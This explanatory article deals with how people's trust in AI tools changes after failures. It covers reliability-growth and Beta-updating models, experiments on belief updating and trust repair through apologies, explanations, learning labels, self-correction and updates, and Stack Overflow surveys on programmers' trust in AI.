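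*Power law (Duane) model*, in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's engineering handbook, gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the typical range of growth slopes in industrial tests. The slope is 1 − β in the notation used here, so the AI tool's 0.5 would be ordinary. In one of the handbook's examples, a system failed ten times in 1,500 hours of testing, and the estimated slope was 0.52. Three of those failures came between hours 712 and 795, and an observer who saw only those 83 hours might have given up on a system that was improving. The ten failures were enough to reveal a trend, but they gave only a rough estimate of the system's reliability. By the end of the test, the estimated average time between failures was 310 hours, with an 80 percent confidence interval of 158 to 549 hours.

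Reliability growth also depends on continued repairs. NIST's *NHPP power law* assumes that engineers keep improving the system during the test and that its failure rate stays at the last level reached afterward. A user therefore has no reason to expect fewer failures from an AI model that nobody is changing. Progress slows even while repairs continue. If the AI tool's β stays at 0.5, its failure rate will not halve again until task 1,600, after 40 more failures.

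Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply the idea to AI by treating retraining, revised policies and tighter limits on a system's actions as repairs. In an early test on self-driving cars, *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) fitted changing failure rates to disengagements, when a car leaves autonomous mode, and adjusted for the distance driven. Pan and colleagues describe records of 479 disengagements in California between December 2017 and November 2019, from cars made by Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. Researchers who analysed these records found reliability growth for some of the manufacturers. They needed the mileage to do this, because it is hard to judge reliability from a count of failures without knowing how much the system was used.

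### How a new version weakens old evidence

Reliability can also change suddenly when a company replaces the model inside a product. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about an AI system expires when its model, its tools or the documents it uses change, and that engineers should retest whatever the change affects. The old record may still be useful if the versions are similar, but it should count for less.

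The Beta model can represent this by shrinking both counts. Say the bookkeeper is at Beta(45, 5) when the company installs a new model. If she decides that each old result should count only a fifth as much as a result from the new model, she moves to Beta(9, 1). She still expects it to be right 90 percent of the time, but she is less sure.

| What happens next | Same version: Beta(45, 5) | New version: Beta(9, 1) |
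|---|---|---|
| One failure | 88% | 82% |
| Three failures | 85% | 69% |
| Ten successes | 92% | 95% |

One failure lowers a user's estimate by 1.8 percentage points under Beta(45, 5) and by 8.2 points under Beta(9, 1). Users who react strongly to the first failure of a new version may therefore be reasonable. They should also be quicker to recognise a good new version, because ten successes raise the estimate by 5 points under Beta(9, 1) and by less than 2 under Beta(45, 5).

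The factor of one fifth is an assumption. The bookkeeper might reasonably keep nearly all the old evidence after a small correction, and almost none after a switch to a completely new model. Shrinking the counts also leaves her estimate at 90 percent, so it allows for uncertainty about the new version but not for any expected improvement. To raise her estimate in advance, she would need other evidence, such as how much earlier updates had helped.

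Past failures also become weaker evidence when a new version replaces the old one. If the old version failed three times on handwritten sevens and the company trained the new one on thousands of sevens, users have less reason to expect the new one to fail on them. The earlier failures still count if the new version makes the same mistake.

### When failures share a cause

The calculations so far also treat each task as an independent test, but AI errors often share a cause. The receipt tool might misread three totals because all three came from a taxi company whose printer puts the decimal point in an odd place. Since the three errors reflect a single fault, the bookkeeper should expect much worse results on that company's receipts, but lower her estimate for other receipts by less than she would after three independent failures.

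A run of failures can be a sign that the failures share a cause. A tool that is right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get any three particular totals wrong only once in 1,000 times. When that happens, the bookkeeper should consider whether the receipts have something in common or the company has changed the model. If the model has changed, the lower estimates for a new version may fit better than those for the old one.

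A record without failures is also weaker evidence when the results share causes. Suppose an AI system correctly totals 300 receipts, ten from each of 30 shops. If results from the same shop have a correlation of 0.5, a common rough correction divides 300 by 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. The record is then equivalent to only about 55 independent receipts, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 1 percent to about 5.5 percent. In the extreme case, when a program always gives the same answer to the same input, passing one test 300 times is no evidence that it will handle any other input correctly.

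The same problem affects oversight by other AI systems. If two AI reviewers each miss 10 percent of errors independently, both will miss only 1 percent of errors. If they run on the same model, they may miss mostly the same errors, and the second reviewer will add little. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together. They warn engineers not to multiply the reliabilities of components without evidence that the components fail independently.

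The self-driving records also show some clustering. After allowing for mileage and a steady trend, Pan and colleagues found that Waymo's monthly disengagements varied about twice as much as independent events would, and Pony AI's about three times as much. The figures for Cruise and Zoox were close to what independence would produce. Clustering makes any trend less certain. For Pony AI, the margin of error should be about 1.7 times as wide as it would be if disengagements were independent. Clustering doesn't prove that one fault caused several disengagements, since a month of difficult routes could have the same effect.

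### How far people's beliefs move

To compare people with the Beta model, researchers must know how firmly they held their beliefs at the start. For example, the small fall in bids for the drawing tool that Anthis and colleagues tested would be reasonable for someone whose initial belief carried as much weight as evidence from about 23 diagrams.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how firmly people held their expectations of an AI. Their 240 American participants used a simulated AI that was right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel planning and 90 percent on questions about pictures. Before each task, participants estimated the AI's chance of being right and said what their estimate would become after one correct or one incorrect answer. For example, someone who expected to drop from 90 to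 about 86 percent after an error was as confident in their estimate as if they had already seen about 20 results. Participants then completed ten trials, saw the correct answer each time and gave a new estimate.

On average, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have under the model. At that rate, a person at Beta(18, 2) would lower her estimate by about 2 points after a failure instead of 4. This suggests that people change their minds too little, although some may have exaggerated in advance how strongly they would react.

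People also carried beliefs from one task to the next. For each 10-point increase in their estimate at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues regard starting afresh as the rational standard because the AI's accuracy differed between the tasks. But participants did not know this in advance, and they were using what appeared to be the same system. Some carryover seems reasonable if they thought its abilities on different tasks might share a cause.

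The average of one half came largely from mixing unchanged estimates with changes of nearly the right size. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same 7,200 trials and found that people left their estimate unchanged in 67 percent of them. When people did change their estimate, they moved it by about 95 percent of the change calculated from the Beta model. This second figure is only descriptive, because it leaves out every trial on which people failed to react.

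A flat line best described the answers of 42 of the 240 people in all three tasks. It did not fit the answers of 125 others in any task. People whose answers never changed had seen results about as surprising as everyone else had. Their answers began about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy and were still that far away at the end of a task, while the rest had reduced their average error to 21 points.

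People may repeat an earlier answer even though their belief has changed slightly. At Beta(45, 5), a success should raise an estimate of 90 percent by only 0.2 points, so a person who answers in whole numbers would reasonably say 90 again. Biswas and colleagues found that a model in which people rounded their answers, and could underweight the evidence, reproduced the share of unchanged answers almost exactly. Rounding to whole numbers is a less plausible explanation for an unchanged answer after a failure, which should lower the estimate by nearly 2 points at Beta(45, 5) and by over 4 at Beta(18, 2).

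Neither analysis settles whether people react too strongly to failures in particular. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, estimated people's reactions to right and wrong answers separately. Their 200 participants each completed 50 trials. In each trial, they saw an animation of coloured dots, an AI's judgement of which colour had more dots, and the AI's stated confidence. They said whether they thought the AI was right and then learned the answer. The AI was right half the time in every group, but it overstated its confidence in one group and understated it in another.

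In the researchers' model, v is a person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, and c is the confidence the AI reports:

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here b is the person's baseline trust, not the count of failures in the Beta model, and w is the weight the person gives to the AI's reported confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to how surprising the result was:

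new b = b + αb × (g − v)

new w = w + αw × (g − v) × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

The value of g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rates αb and αw can differ between right and wrong answers.

If a person gives the AI an 80 percent chance of being right, g − v is 0.20 after a right answer and −0.80 after a wrong one. With equal learning rates, the wrong answer would move baseline trust four times as far, as in the Beta model. With the overconfident AI, the estimated learning rate αb was 0.46 after wrong answers and 0.29 after right ones, which raises the ratio to about six. With the underconfident AI, the rates were 0.14 after wrong answers and 0.51 after right ones, so right and wrong answers would move baseline trust by nearly the same amount. When the AI's confidence was neither too high nor too low, the two learning rates were more alike.

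People learned most about baseline trust from results that showed what was wrong with the AI's confidence, such as a confident mistake, so they did not always give failures extra weight. The learning rates for w showed the opposite pattern. With the overconfident AI, they were 0.55 after right answers and 0.05 after wrong ones. All these rates are estimates from a model that matched 75 percent of people's decisions.

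These results differ from those of Guo and Yang, who found that failures generally affected trust more than successes did. The drone operators rated their trust, while the participants in the dot experiment earned a cent for each correct judgement about the AI. Paying people for accuracy may encourage them to learn how often a system fails, while a trust rating may also reflect how much they dislike its failures.

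Some people in the dot experiment also failed to learn. In another group, the AI was more likely to be wrong when it reported high confidence, and 44 percent of participants still judged it correctly in no more than 60 percent of the last 20 trials. In the other groups, fewer than 15 percent did this badly.

### Whether to trust or check

An estimate of reliability matters most when it changes what a person does. Suppose checking a total costs the bookkeeper 30 cents of her time, and missing a wrong one costs her $2. If her checks catch every error, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 15 percent. At Beta(18, 2) she expects 10 percent of totals to be wrong, so she can accept them unchecked. After three failures she expects 22 percent, so she should start checking. If the next 11 totals are right, her estimate falls below 15 percent and she can stop, long before she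 returns to her original level of trust. This calculation undervalues checking because it doesn't count the benefit of noticing sooner if the tool gets worse.

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) study the choice between trusting an AI and checking it. They define trust as checking less often, and they use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In their model, developers choose between safe AI, which costs them more to provide, and unsafe AI, which may bring a penalty. Users choose whether to adopt the AI and how often to check it. The results come from this model and simulations, not from observations of real users.

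One type of user checks every round until the AI has been safe θ times in a row, then checks each later round with probability p. If a check costs ε and the game lasts r rounds, this user's average cost per round with a safe developer is:

(θε + (r − θ)pε) ÷ r

In the main simulations, a user of this type interacted with the AI 10 times (r = 10). The user checked the first three interactions (θ = 3) and, if those were safe, checked each later one with probability 0.25 (p = 0.25). When the AI behaves safely throughout, checking costs an average of 0.475ε per interaction, where ε is the cost of one check. This is less than half the cost of checking every time. A user who finds unsafe behaviour goes back to the stricter strategy.

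Bashir and colleagues found three lasting outcomes: users may reject unsafe AI, widely adopt unsafe AI, or widely adopt safe AI. Safe AI is widely adopted when the penalty for unsafe AI exceeds the extra cost of safety and checking costs little enough for users to do it at least occasionally. In simulations with a smaller penalty, low-cost checks were enough to make developers provide safe AI. When checks cost more, periods of safety alternated with periods of exploitation. At the highest cost, most users adopted the AI without checking, developers switched to unsafe AI, and users then abandoned it.

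Real users would need to see more than three good results before checking less. In the model, a developer provides either safe or unsafe AI for a whole game, so one check reveals which. A real AI tool usually works on some tasks and fails on others, and three correct results in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63 percent, by the exact version of the 3 ÷ n calculation.

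## What makes people trust a system again after it has failed?

A run of correct results is the soundest reason to trust a system again, but it can take a long time to build. The bookkeeper, for example, needed 27 correct totals to make up for three wrong ones. Companies and designers therefore look for faster methods of trust repair, which means anything they do to restore trust after a failure. They can program the system to apologise, show users that it learns, let users change its output, bring in something else to correct it, or replace the faulty version. Some of these steps give people new information about how often the system will fail, while others only make the failure easier to forgive.

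Trust is harder to repair than to win, according to *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, a study of online health consultations. People often trust a newcomer until something goes wrong. A failure can push their trust below its starting level, and it leaves them upset and worried about further harm.

### Apologies, explanations, denials and promises

Most research on what a system should say after a failure compares apologies, explanations, denials and promises. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives examples for a robot that takes an item to the wrong room. The robot can explain that it mixed up the room numbers, apologise and promise not to do it again, or deny the mistake and blame the information it received. In a longer explanation, the robot says that there was a smudge on its cameras and that a staff member has cleaned the lens. Anyone who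 believes this has a reason to expect fewer wrong deliveries, which an apology alone does not provide.

Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, tested four ways for a robot to repair trust after repeated mistakes. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's summary, *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!* (2023), 240 participants each worked on a task with a robot that sometimes made mistakes and then tried to repair the damage. After three mistakes, none of the four responses had fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) also reports that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at restoring people's belief in a robot's ability and integrity as its failures accumulate.

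Robert compared the result to the saying "three strikes and you're out", but the result does not show that people lose patience at exactly three mistakes. *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that the robot kept failing, so trust may not have had time to recover before the next mistake. An apology that fully restored trust would also have left people trusting the robot too much, because its three mistakes were good evidence that it was less reliable than they first thought. Esterwood advised that a robot should master a task before it tries to win back trust.

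In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) measured people's trust in a robot before and after each of its apologies. Thirty university students worked with a four-legged robot with a small screen and a loudspeaker. In one task it fetched foam blocks for a wall they were building, and in the other it counted the bricks left in a store. In each task the robot first succeeded and then failed by design, after which it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Before the students worked with the robot, their average trust was 65.3 on a scale from 0 to 100.

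| Moment | Fetching blocks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After the success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a short pause | 65.2 | 61.0 |

Students regained 44 percent of the trust they had lost in the first task and 38 percent in the second. Naderi and colleagues credit the apology, but an apology followed every failure in the experiment, so nobody knows how much trust would have recovered without one. Some of the shock might have worn off anyway by the time the students answered the next questionnaire.

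The apology improved people's view of the robot's manner more than their view of its work. While the robot fetched blocks, a group of ratings that included friendliness and communication recovered to the high 70s, about as high as before the failure. Ratings of competence and consistency had also been in the 70s but recovered only to the low 60s. Several of the students who were most sceptical of robots said that immediate action would matter more than an apology on a noisy building site with work to finish.

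After the robot's first failure, 90 percent of the students would have given it another chance at a similar task, compared with 63 percent after the second. Some who gave up on the robot cited its two errors in two simple tasks, while some who would still use it said it deserved one more try because it had apologized and clearly admitted a mistake. Both decisions were defensible, since the robot had by then succeeded twice and failed twice.

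Explanations appear to restore trust better than apologies alone. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite experiments in which specific explanations worked better than general admissions of error, and adding an apology to the explanation helped further. TU Dortmund describes an online experiment in which 261 people interacted with conversational AI agents after a simulated failure. Some agents responded as a person might, with an apology or a follow-up question. Others explained the particular output or showed what would have changed it. Both approaches restored people's stated trust to a similar degree, but more people kept using the agents that gave explanations.

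In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), people generally preferred a chatbot's apology to explain the error rather than be routine or empathetic, but they disagreed about which kind was best when the chatbot had made something up. Some found the replies too long. The study had no group that received no apology, so it cannot show that any of the apologies was better than a simple correction. A chatbot's explanation of its error also comes from the same model that made it, and may be as wrong as the original answer.

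Findings also differ on whether a robot should blame itself or outside factors. *WSM-Aware HRI* describes experiments in which robots that accepted the blame kept more trust than robots that denied a mistake, and in some conditions a denial did worse than no response. But *When Robots Say No* describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which the most effective explanation blamed outside factors. These findings may be compatible, because a robot can admit that it went the wrong way and still say that a blocked corridor caused it. An outside cause may seem less likely to recur than a fault in the robot, but that explanation stops working if the robot then gets lost in a clear corridor.

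A promise is riskier because the next failure can break it. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment in which trust fell further when a robot promised to do better and failed again than when it had not responded to the first failure. Part of this may simply be that the promise had raised trust first. Suppose the bookkeeper's tool misreads 30 percent of handwritten sevens, and the company promises that it has fixed the fault. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the fix worked, in which case the tool would misread only 2 percent. Her expected error rate on sevens is then:

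0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%

If the tool misreads the next seven, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that the fix worked to about 21 percent, and her expected error rate rises to about 24 percent. Without the promise, she would have expected a 30 percent error rate all along, and another misread seven would hardly have surprised her. The broken promise therefore causes a much larger fall in her trust, even though she still thinks slightly better of the tool than if the company had said nothing. The company may suffer the lasting damage, because she has less reason to believe its next promise.

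### Evidence that a system learns

Unlike a promise to improve, a record of past improvement gives people evidence that a system can get better. Many people need that evidence because they doubt that algorithms can learn at all. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) examined this doubt and tried to change it in seven studies reported in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*. They preregistered the studies, recording their plans before collecting the data.

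In the first study, 200 people rated how much a human and an algorithm could learn while doing a task. The human scored 5.78 out of 7 for recommending medical treatment, and the algorithm scored 4.60. In the second study, people read about either a psychologist or an algorithm that judged personality traits, both of which had been right 80 percent of the time. People trusted the psychologist slightly more (4.99 against 4.62) and rated the psychologist much higher on the ability to learn from mistakes (5.77 against 4.48). A statistical analysis linked the difference in trust to the difference in perceived ability to learn.

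Reich and colleagues then showed some people a record that improved from 60 percent correct in the first three months to 70 percent in the first six months and 80 percent in the first year. Others saw only the final 80 percent. Trust in the algorithm was 5.00 with the improving record and 4.48 without it, while trust in the psychologist was almost the same either way. People seem to have already assumed that a psychologist would learn.

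The next study asked 300 people to choose either a psychologist or an algorithm to judge another person's personality, with the chance of a $1 bonus if the judgment was accurate. They knew nothing about the psychologist's record. When they knew nothing about the algorithm's either, 27 percent chose the algorithm. This rose to 51 percent when they saw that it was right 80 percent of the time, and to 66 percent when they saw that it had improved to that level. Showing the algorithm's accuracy thus had a larger effect than showing its improvement.

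Reich and colleagues treat the improving algorithm and the steady one as equally accurate, but a careful reader might conclude that the improving one was more accurate by the end of the year. The figures for the first six months and the first year seem to include the earlier months. If the algorithm made the same number of judgements every month, it must have been right 80 percent of the time in months four to six to reach 70 percent over the half-year, and 90 percent of the time in the second half to reach 80 percent over the whole year. That would be a good reason to trust it more than an algorithm that had been right 80 percent of the time throughout. However, the same reasoning applies to the psychologist, whose improving record did not increase trust, so most people probably did not make this calculation.

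The seventh study removed this ambiguity by giving separate figures for each year. Some people read that an algorithm choosing art for an online gallery had sold 55 percent of its choices two years ago, 60 percent last year and 65 percent so far this year. Others read that it had sold 65 percent over two years. On a scale from 0 for a human curator to 100 for the algorithm, average preference was 48 with the improving record and 41 with the flat one. The improving algorithm had the worse record overall and was no better now, so people favoured it more because they expected it to keep improving. Even with the improving record, people slightly preferred the curator on average.

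These participants read about mistakes that did not affect them. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) came closer to real use by letting people watch an adviser at work. Its 452 participants made forecasts for a bonus and decided how far to rely on advice from a human or an algorithm. People who had not seen the adviser's earlier results relied equally on both. Those who had seen the adviser err relied less on the algorithm, unless they had watched it improve.

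Berger and colleagues' result is stronger evidence of trust repair because people could see the improvement, and it came from the same system whose errors had put them off. But the result applies to an objective forecasting task in which people could measure every error, which people who ask a chatbot for advice usually cannot do.

### When a "learning" label is a repair and when it is a deception

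A company can also increase trust by saying that its algorithm learns. Reich and colleagues described one of four advisers on an online dating service to each participant, always with a record of 85 percent good matches. A "traditional analytical algorithm" scored 4.47 out of 7 for trust, while a "machine learning algorithm" scored 5.05, about the same as a psychologist or an algorithm whose record had improved. The description of the machine learning algorithm said that it learned more with each mistake. The word "traditional" might have made the first algorithm sound outdated, so the researchers ran another study with plainer names and no description. People chose whether they or the computer should judge the quality of a picture, and 44 percent chose the computer when it was called an "algorithm", compared with 67 percent when it was called a "machine learning algorithm".

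Nothing in that last study indicated that the second algorithm was better, but Reich and colleagues still advise companies that the extra words are "well worth including". They argue that the label is accurate because almost all algorithms now on the market update constantly. In their view, it corrects the false belief that algorithms cannot learn and helps people who would otherwise turn down good advice.

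The weakness of that argument is that "machine learning" can mean either training before a company releases a system or learning that continues while people use it, a distinction Berger and colleagues draw. The bookkeeper's tool may have learned to read receipts from millions of examples and not changed since its release. The label would be true of how the company made the tool, but she could easily take it to mean that the tool will learn from the seven receipts it misread this morning. A company that knowingly lets her believe this is deceiving her, however accurate the tool may be.

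Even a true label carries little information if almost every product has one. How far it should change her expectations depends on how common it is among tools that improve and among tools that don't:

odds after seeing the label = odds before × (share of improving tools with the label ÷ share of other tools with the label)

Suppose half of all receipt tools improve after release, and some carry a label saying they do. If the label appears on 90 percent of the tools that improve and 90 percent of those that don't, a labelled tool still has only a 50 percent chance of improving. If it appears on only 30 percent of the tools that don't improve, the chance rises to 75 percent. The label becomes useful evidence when companies whose tools don't improve can't use it, for example because an outside tester has to confirm the improvement first.

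*Preventing algorithm aversion: People are willing to use algorithms with a learning label* (2025) gives some support to both sides. In five studies, 1,167 participants could earn money by using algorithms or their advice in finance or health tasks. They used algorithms with a "learning" label more than those without one. Once accuracy had passed a certain threshold, use of the labelled algorithms also grew faster as the advice became more accurate. The label may therefore help people notice or act on a real improvement, which would bring their trust closer to the system's reliability. But it would harm people if it also attracted them to an algorithm that had not improved.

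Whether the label repairs trust depends on how accurate the tool is. If the bookkeeper expects the tool to get 60 percent of handwritten totals right and it gets 70 percent right, a label that raises her estimate by 10 points makes her trust accurate. If the tool gets only 50 percent right, her estimate is already 10 points too high, and the same label makes it 20 points too high. A published accuracy record is safer because it would show different figures for the two tools.

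### Letting people change the output

Control gives people another reason to return to an imperfect system, since they no longer have to accept everything it produces. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had earlier shown that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. In *Overcoming algorithm aversion* (2018), they tested whether a little control would bring people back. Participants earned money for accurate forecasts and chose between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result.

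People who could make only very small changes to the algorithm's forecasts were much more willing to use it than people who could make none, and greater freedom added little to its appeal. Those who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and more willing to use the algorithm again. This suggests that people wanted some say in the result more than they wanted the power to overrule the algorithm.

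A tight limit also protects people from their own bad corrections. If a model predicts a score of 64 out of 100 and the user can move it by no more than 2 points, her changes can make the forecast at most 2 points worse. If she rejects the model, her own guess could be wrong by 20. The limit is a disadvantage when she has important information that the model lacks, such as that a student was ill during the exam, because 2 points may be far too small a correction.

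Letting people make small adjustments to a system's output suits forecasts better than many other tasks. If a bookkeeping tool reads €17 on a receipt as €71, it is wrong by €54, and permission to adjust the total by €2 would be useless. The bookkeeper needs to be able to replace the figure, and to see the receipt so she knows when to do it. This oversight can make the accounts more accurate as well as make her more comfortable with the tool. Even with forecasts, a small adjustment to a badly wrong one might only give someone a false sense that she has dealt with the problem.

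### Who should correct the mistake

Having something other than the user correct an error improves the result but may not increase trust. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) compared three sources of correction for a chatbot called Drew. After making small talk with 120 participants, Drew made a false statement about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, one group received the correction from Drew, another from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and the third from a web page.

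All three corrections changed people's beliefs about the facts by similar amounts. They left people with different opinions of Drew:

| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness (out of 7) | Drew's expertise (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |

Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility. Their experiment supports only the claim that Drew kept more credibility after correcting itself than after an outside correction. Drew made a mistake in every group, so the results can't show whether self-correction prevented the damage or only reduced it. Also, in the two groups without self-correction, Drew's last statement on the subject was still false.

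Some people concluded more than the experiment justified. One wrote that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", but the researchers had planned both the mistake and the correction, and nothing indicated that Drew would make fewer mistakes in future. A self-correction can therefore lead people to expect improvement even when the system hasn't changed, just as a "learning" label can. People who had told Drew more about themselves also changed their beliefs more when Drew delivered the correction, but not when another source did. A friendly chatbot may therefore be better at correcting people, though it would be worrying if the same friendliness made its errors more convincing.

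Self-correction also works only on errors the system can detect. A chatbot that confidently states a falsehood may repeat it when asked to check. Outside oversight can catch such errors. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people trust an AI overseer more after it has caught an error. The overseer in that experiment checked a human adviser, so the findings are more about trust in the checker than trust in a faulty AI.

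In one study, 157 participants played students choosing courses with an academic adviser. In half the versions of the task, the adviser overlooked an invalid choice. Some advisers then found the error themselves in a rule book, some found it by asking an AI assistant to check, and others had an assistant that flagged it automatically. Every student ended up with a valid timetable, but those who had seen an error trusted the adviser less. With no AI involved, trust in the adviser was 84.6 out of 100 after a session without errors and 63.9 after a session with one.

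Students' trust in the AI assistant did not increase after it caught the mistake. Kim and colleagues suggest that a correction shows both that the process can recover and that the adviser needed help. The assistant never failed and gave no reasons or level of confidence, so students had little basis for judging how good it was and may have treated it as a routine part of the procedure.

The AI may have reduced how much trust the adviser lost after an error. People's willingness to use the adviser again was 2.0 points lower on a seven-point scale without AI, 1.2 points lower when the adviser had asked the AI to check, and 0.6 points lower when the AI had intervened automatically. But the differences between these drops were not statistically significant, and the experiment was only large enough to reliably detect a medium-sized effect. For now, preventing harm is a better reason for a company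 to add oversight than regaining people's trust in the product.

Repairing the practical damage may also help. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted a robot more when it tried to fix its failure, even imperfectly, than when it did nothing. The bookkeeper's tool might find every earlier receipt with the same kind of seven and mark those totals for her to check. She would get corrected accounts and a better idea of how far the fault had spread.

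### How an improvement can disturb trust

An update that fixes the fault is the most convincing repair. Sen and Lee describe a 2024 experiment by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves in which a visible improvement in a system's behaviour raised trust above its original level. None of the verbal repairs that Esterwood and Robert tested fully restored trust. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but their results fit the evidence from Berger and colleagues that people respond to improvement they can see.

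However, an update can make a system worse at something it used to do well. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied people who make decisions with an AI system and gradually learn when to rely on it. They showed that an update can make the AI more accurate but the team less effective, because the new errors may occur in cases where people have learned to trust the system.

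Suppose a bookkeeper uses an AI tool to read 800 printed and 200 handwritten receipts a month. She has learned that it reads print well, so she checks only the handwritten totals and catches every error among them.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 800 printed receipts | 16 (2%) | 32 (4%) |
| Errors on 200 handwritten receipts | 60 (30%) | 10 (5%) |
| Overall accuracy | 92.4% | 95.8% |
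| Errors that reach the accounts | 16 | 32 |

The new version makes 34 fewer errors, and the company can truthfully advertise it as more accurate. But if the bookkeeper keeps her old habits, twice as many errors reach the accounts, because her trust was well calibrated to the old version. She also spends time checking handwritten totals that are now nearly always right.

Bansal and colleagues proposed a measure of how well an update preserves what users have learned:

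compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

The old tool read 924 of the 1,000 receipts correctly. If the new one misreads 20 of those, its compatibility is 904 ÷ 924, or about 98 percent. A tool with a score this high can still cause serious problems, because the 20 new errors do more damage if they are all on receipts that the bookkeeper no longer checks.

In tests on three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training did not produce compatible updates. They proposed adding a training penalty for cases the new model gets wrong and the old one got right. A heavier penalty preserves more of the old model's correct answers but can reduce the gain in overall accuracy. The best balance depends on how people use the system. If users check every answer, the most accurate model is probably best, but users who have stopped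 checking some kinds of answer need those answers to stay reliable.

The same risk applies to a chatbot, though it is harder to measure because the chatbot's work is open-ended. A new version might write better code but worse contract summaries, and a lawyer who had learned to trust the summaries would gain nothing from the average improvement.

A company can reduce the damage by telling users what has got worse as well as what has improved. The bookkeeper can also protect herself by checking a sample of printed receipts after each update she hears about, including the kinds the old version never got wrong.

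## Has trust in AI fallen as people have used it more?

Trust in AI appears to have fallen among programmers. In an annual survey by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's technical questions, the share who trusted the accuracy of AI tools fell from 43 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025, while the share who used the tools rose from 62 to 79 percent. Part of the fall in trust may be due to changes in the survey's questions and respondents over the years. Programmers are a useful group to start with because they can check much of what AI gives them by reading the code and running it. A crash gives them the kind of feedback that helped people in the laboratory notice a bad adviser.

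### What programmers said from 2023 to 2025

Trust in AI tools fell between 2023 and 2025 among respondents to Stack Overflow's developer surveys. In 2023, 3 percent highly trusted the tools' accuracy and 39 percent somewhat trusted it (TechRepublic, *Stack Overflow's 2023 Developer Survey*), while 27 percent distrusted it (Wright, *Developers*, 2023). In 2025, 33 percent trusted it (Waters, *Stack Overflow Survey*, 2026) and 46 percent distrusted it (Stack Overflow, *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low*, 2025). The 2024 results are in Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024).

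| Year | Use AI tools | View them favourably | Trust their accuracy | Distrust their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 77% | 42% | 27% |
| 2024 | 62% | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 2025 | 79% | 60% | 33% | 46% |

Trust did not fall steadily as use rose. Use grew by 18 points between 2023 and 2024 while trust hardly changed, and almost all the change in trust came a year later.

In 2024, fewer than half of respondents trusted the tools' accuracy, but about 76 percent expected AI to be more integrated into how they wrote code a year later, and 80 percent expected the same for testing code. Some may have expected the tools to improve, and others may only have known what their employers were planning.

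Stack Overflow has published two other figures for trust in 2025. *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that trust fell from 40 percent to 29 percent. The 40 percent seems to include only the 40.3 percent of people who somewhat trusted AI in 2024, not the 2.7 percent who highly trusted it, and the 29 percent probably leaves out the same group. Stack Overflow's 2026 results give the previous year's figure as 31 percent, without an explanation. The 33 percent is the best figure to compare with 2024's 43 percent, because both appear to include everyone who trusted AI highly or somewhat.

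### How much of the fall came from a change in who answered

In 2024, Stack Overflow seems to have asked only people who used AI about their trust in it. The question received 37,302 answers, and about 37,600 people had said they used AI tools. If Stack Overflow asked everyone in 2025, the answers would include people who did not use AI, who made up 21.5 percent of respondents that year.

The effect could be large. Suppose that none of the non-users trusted AI and all of them distrusted it. Among the 78.5 percent who used it, the figures would then be:

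trust among users = 33 ÷ 78.5 = 42%

distrust among users = (46 − 21.5) ÷ 78.5 = 31%

These are almost exactly the figures for 2024, so in this extreme case users would have lost no trust. Some non-users surely have a neutral or good opinion of AI, so part of the fall is probably real. But other results also look like the effect of a wider group of respondents. Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) shows that unfavourable views of AI tools rose from 6 to 20 percent in one year, but people with no plans to use AI appear to have skipped that question too in 2024.

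Researchers could answer this question by comparing AI users only with other AI users, since Stack Overflow publishes each person's survey answers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) uses those answers to track AI use. It warns that the respondents are not a random sample, because they choose to take part and Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list.

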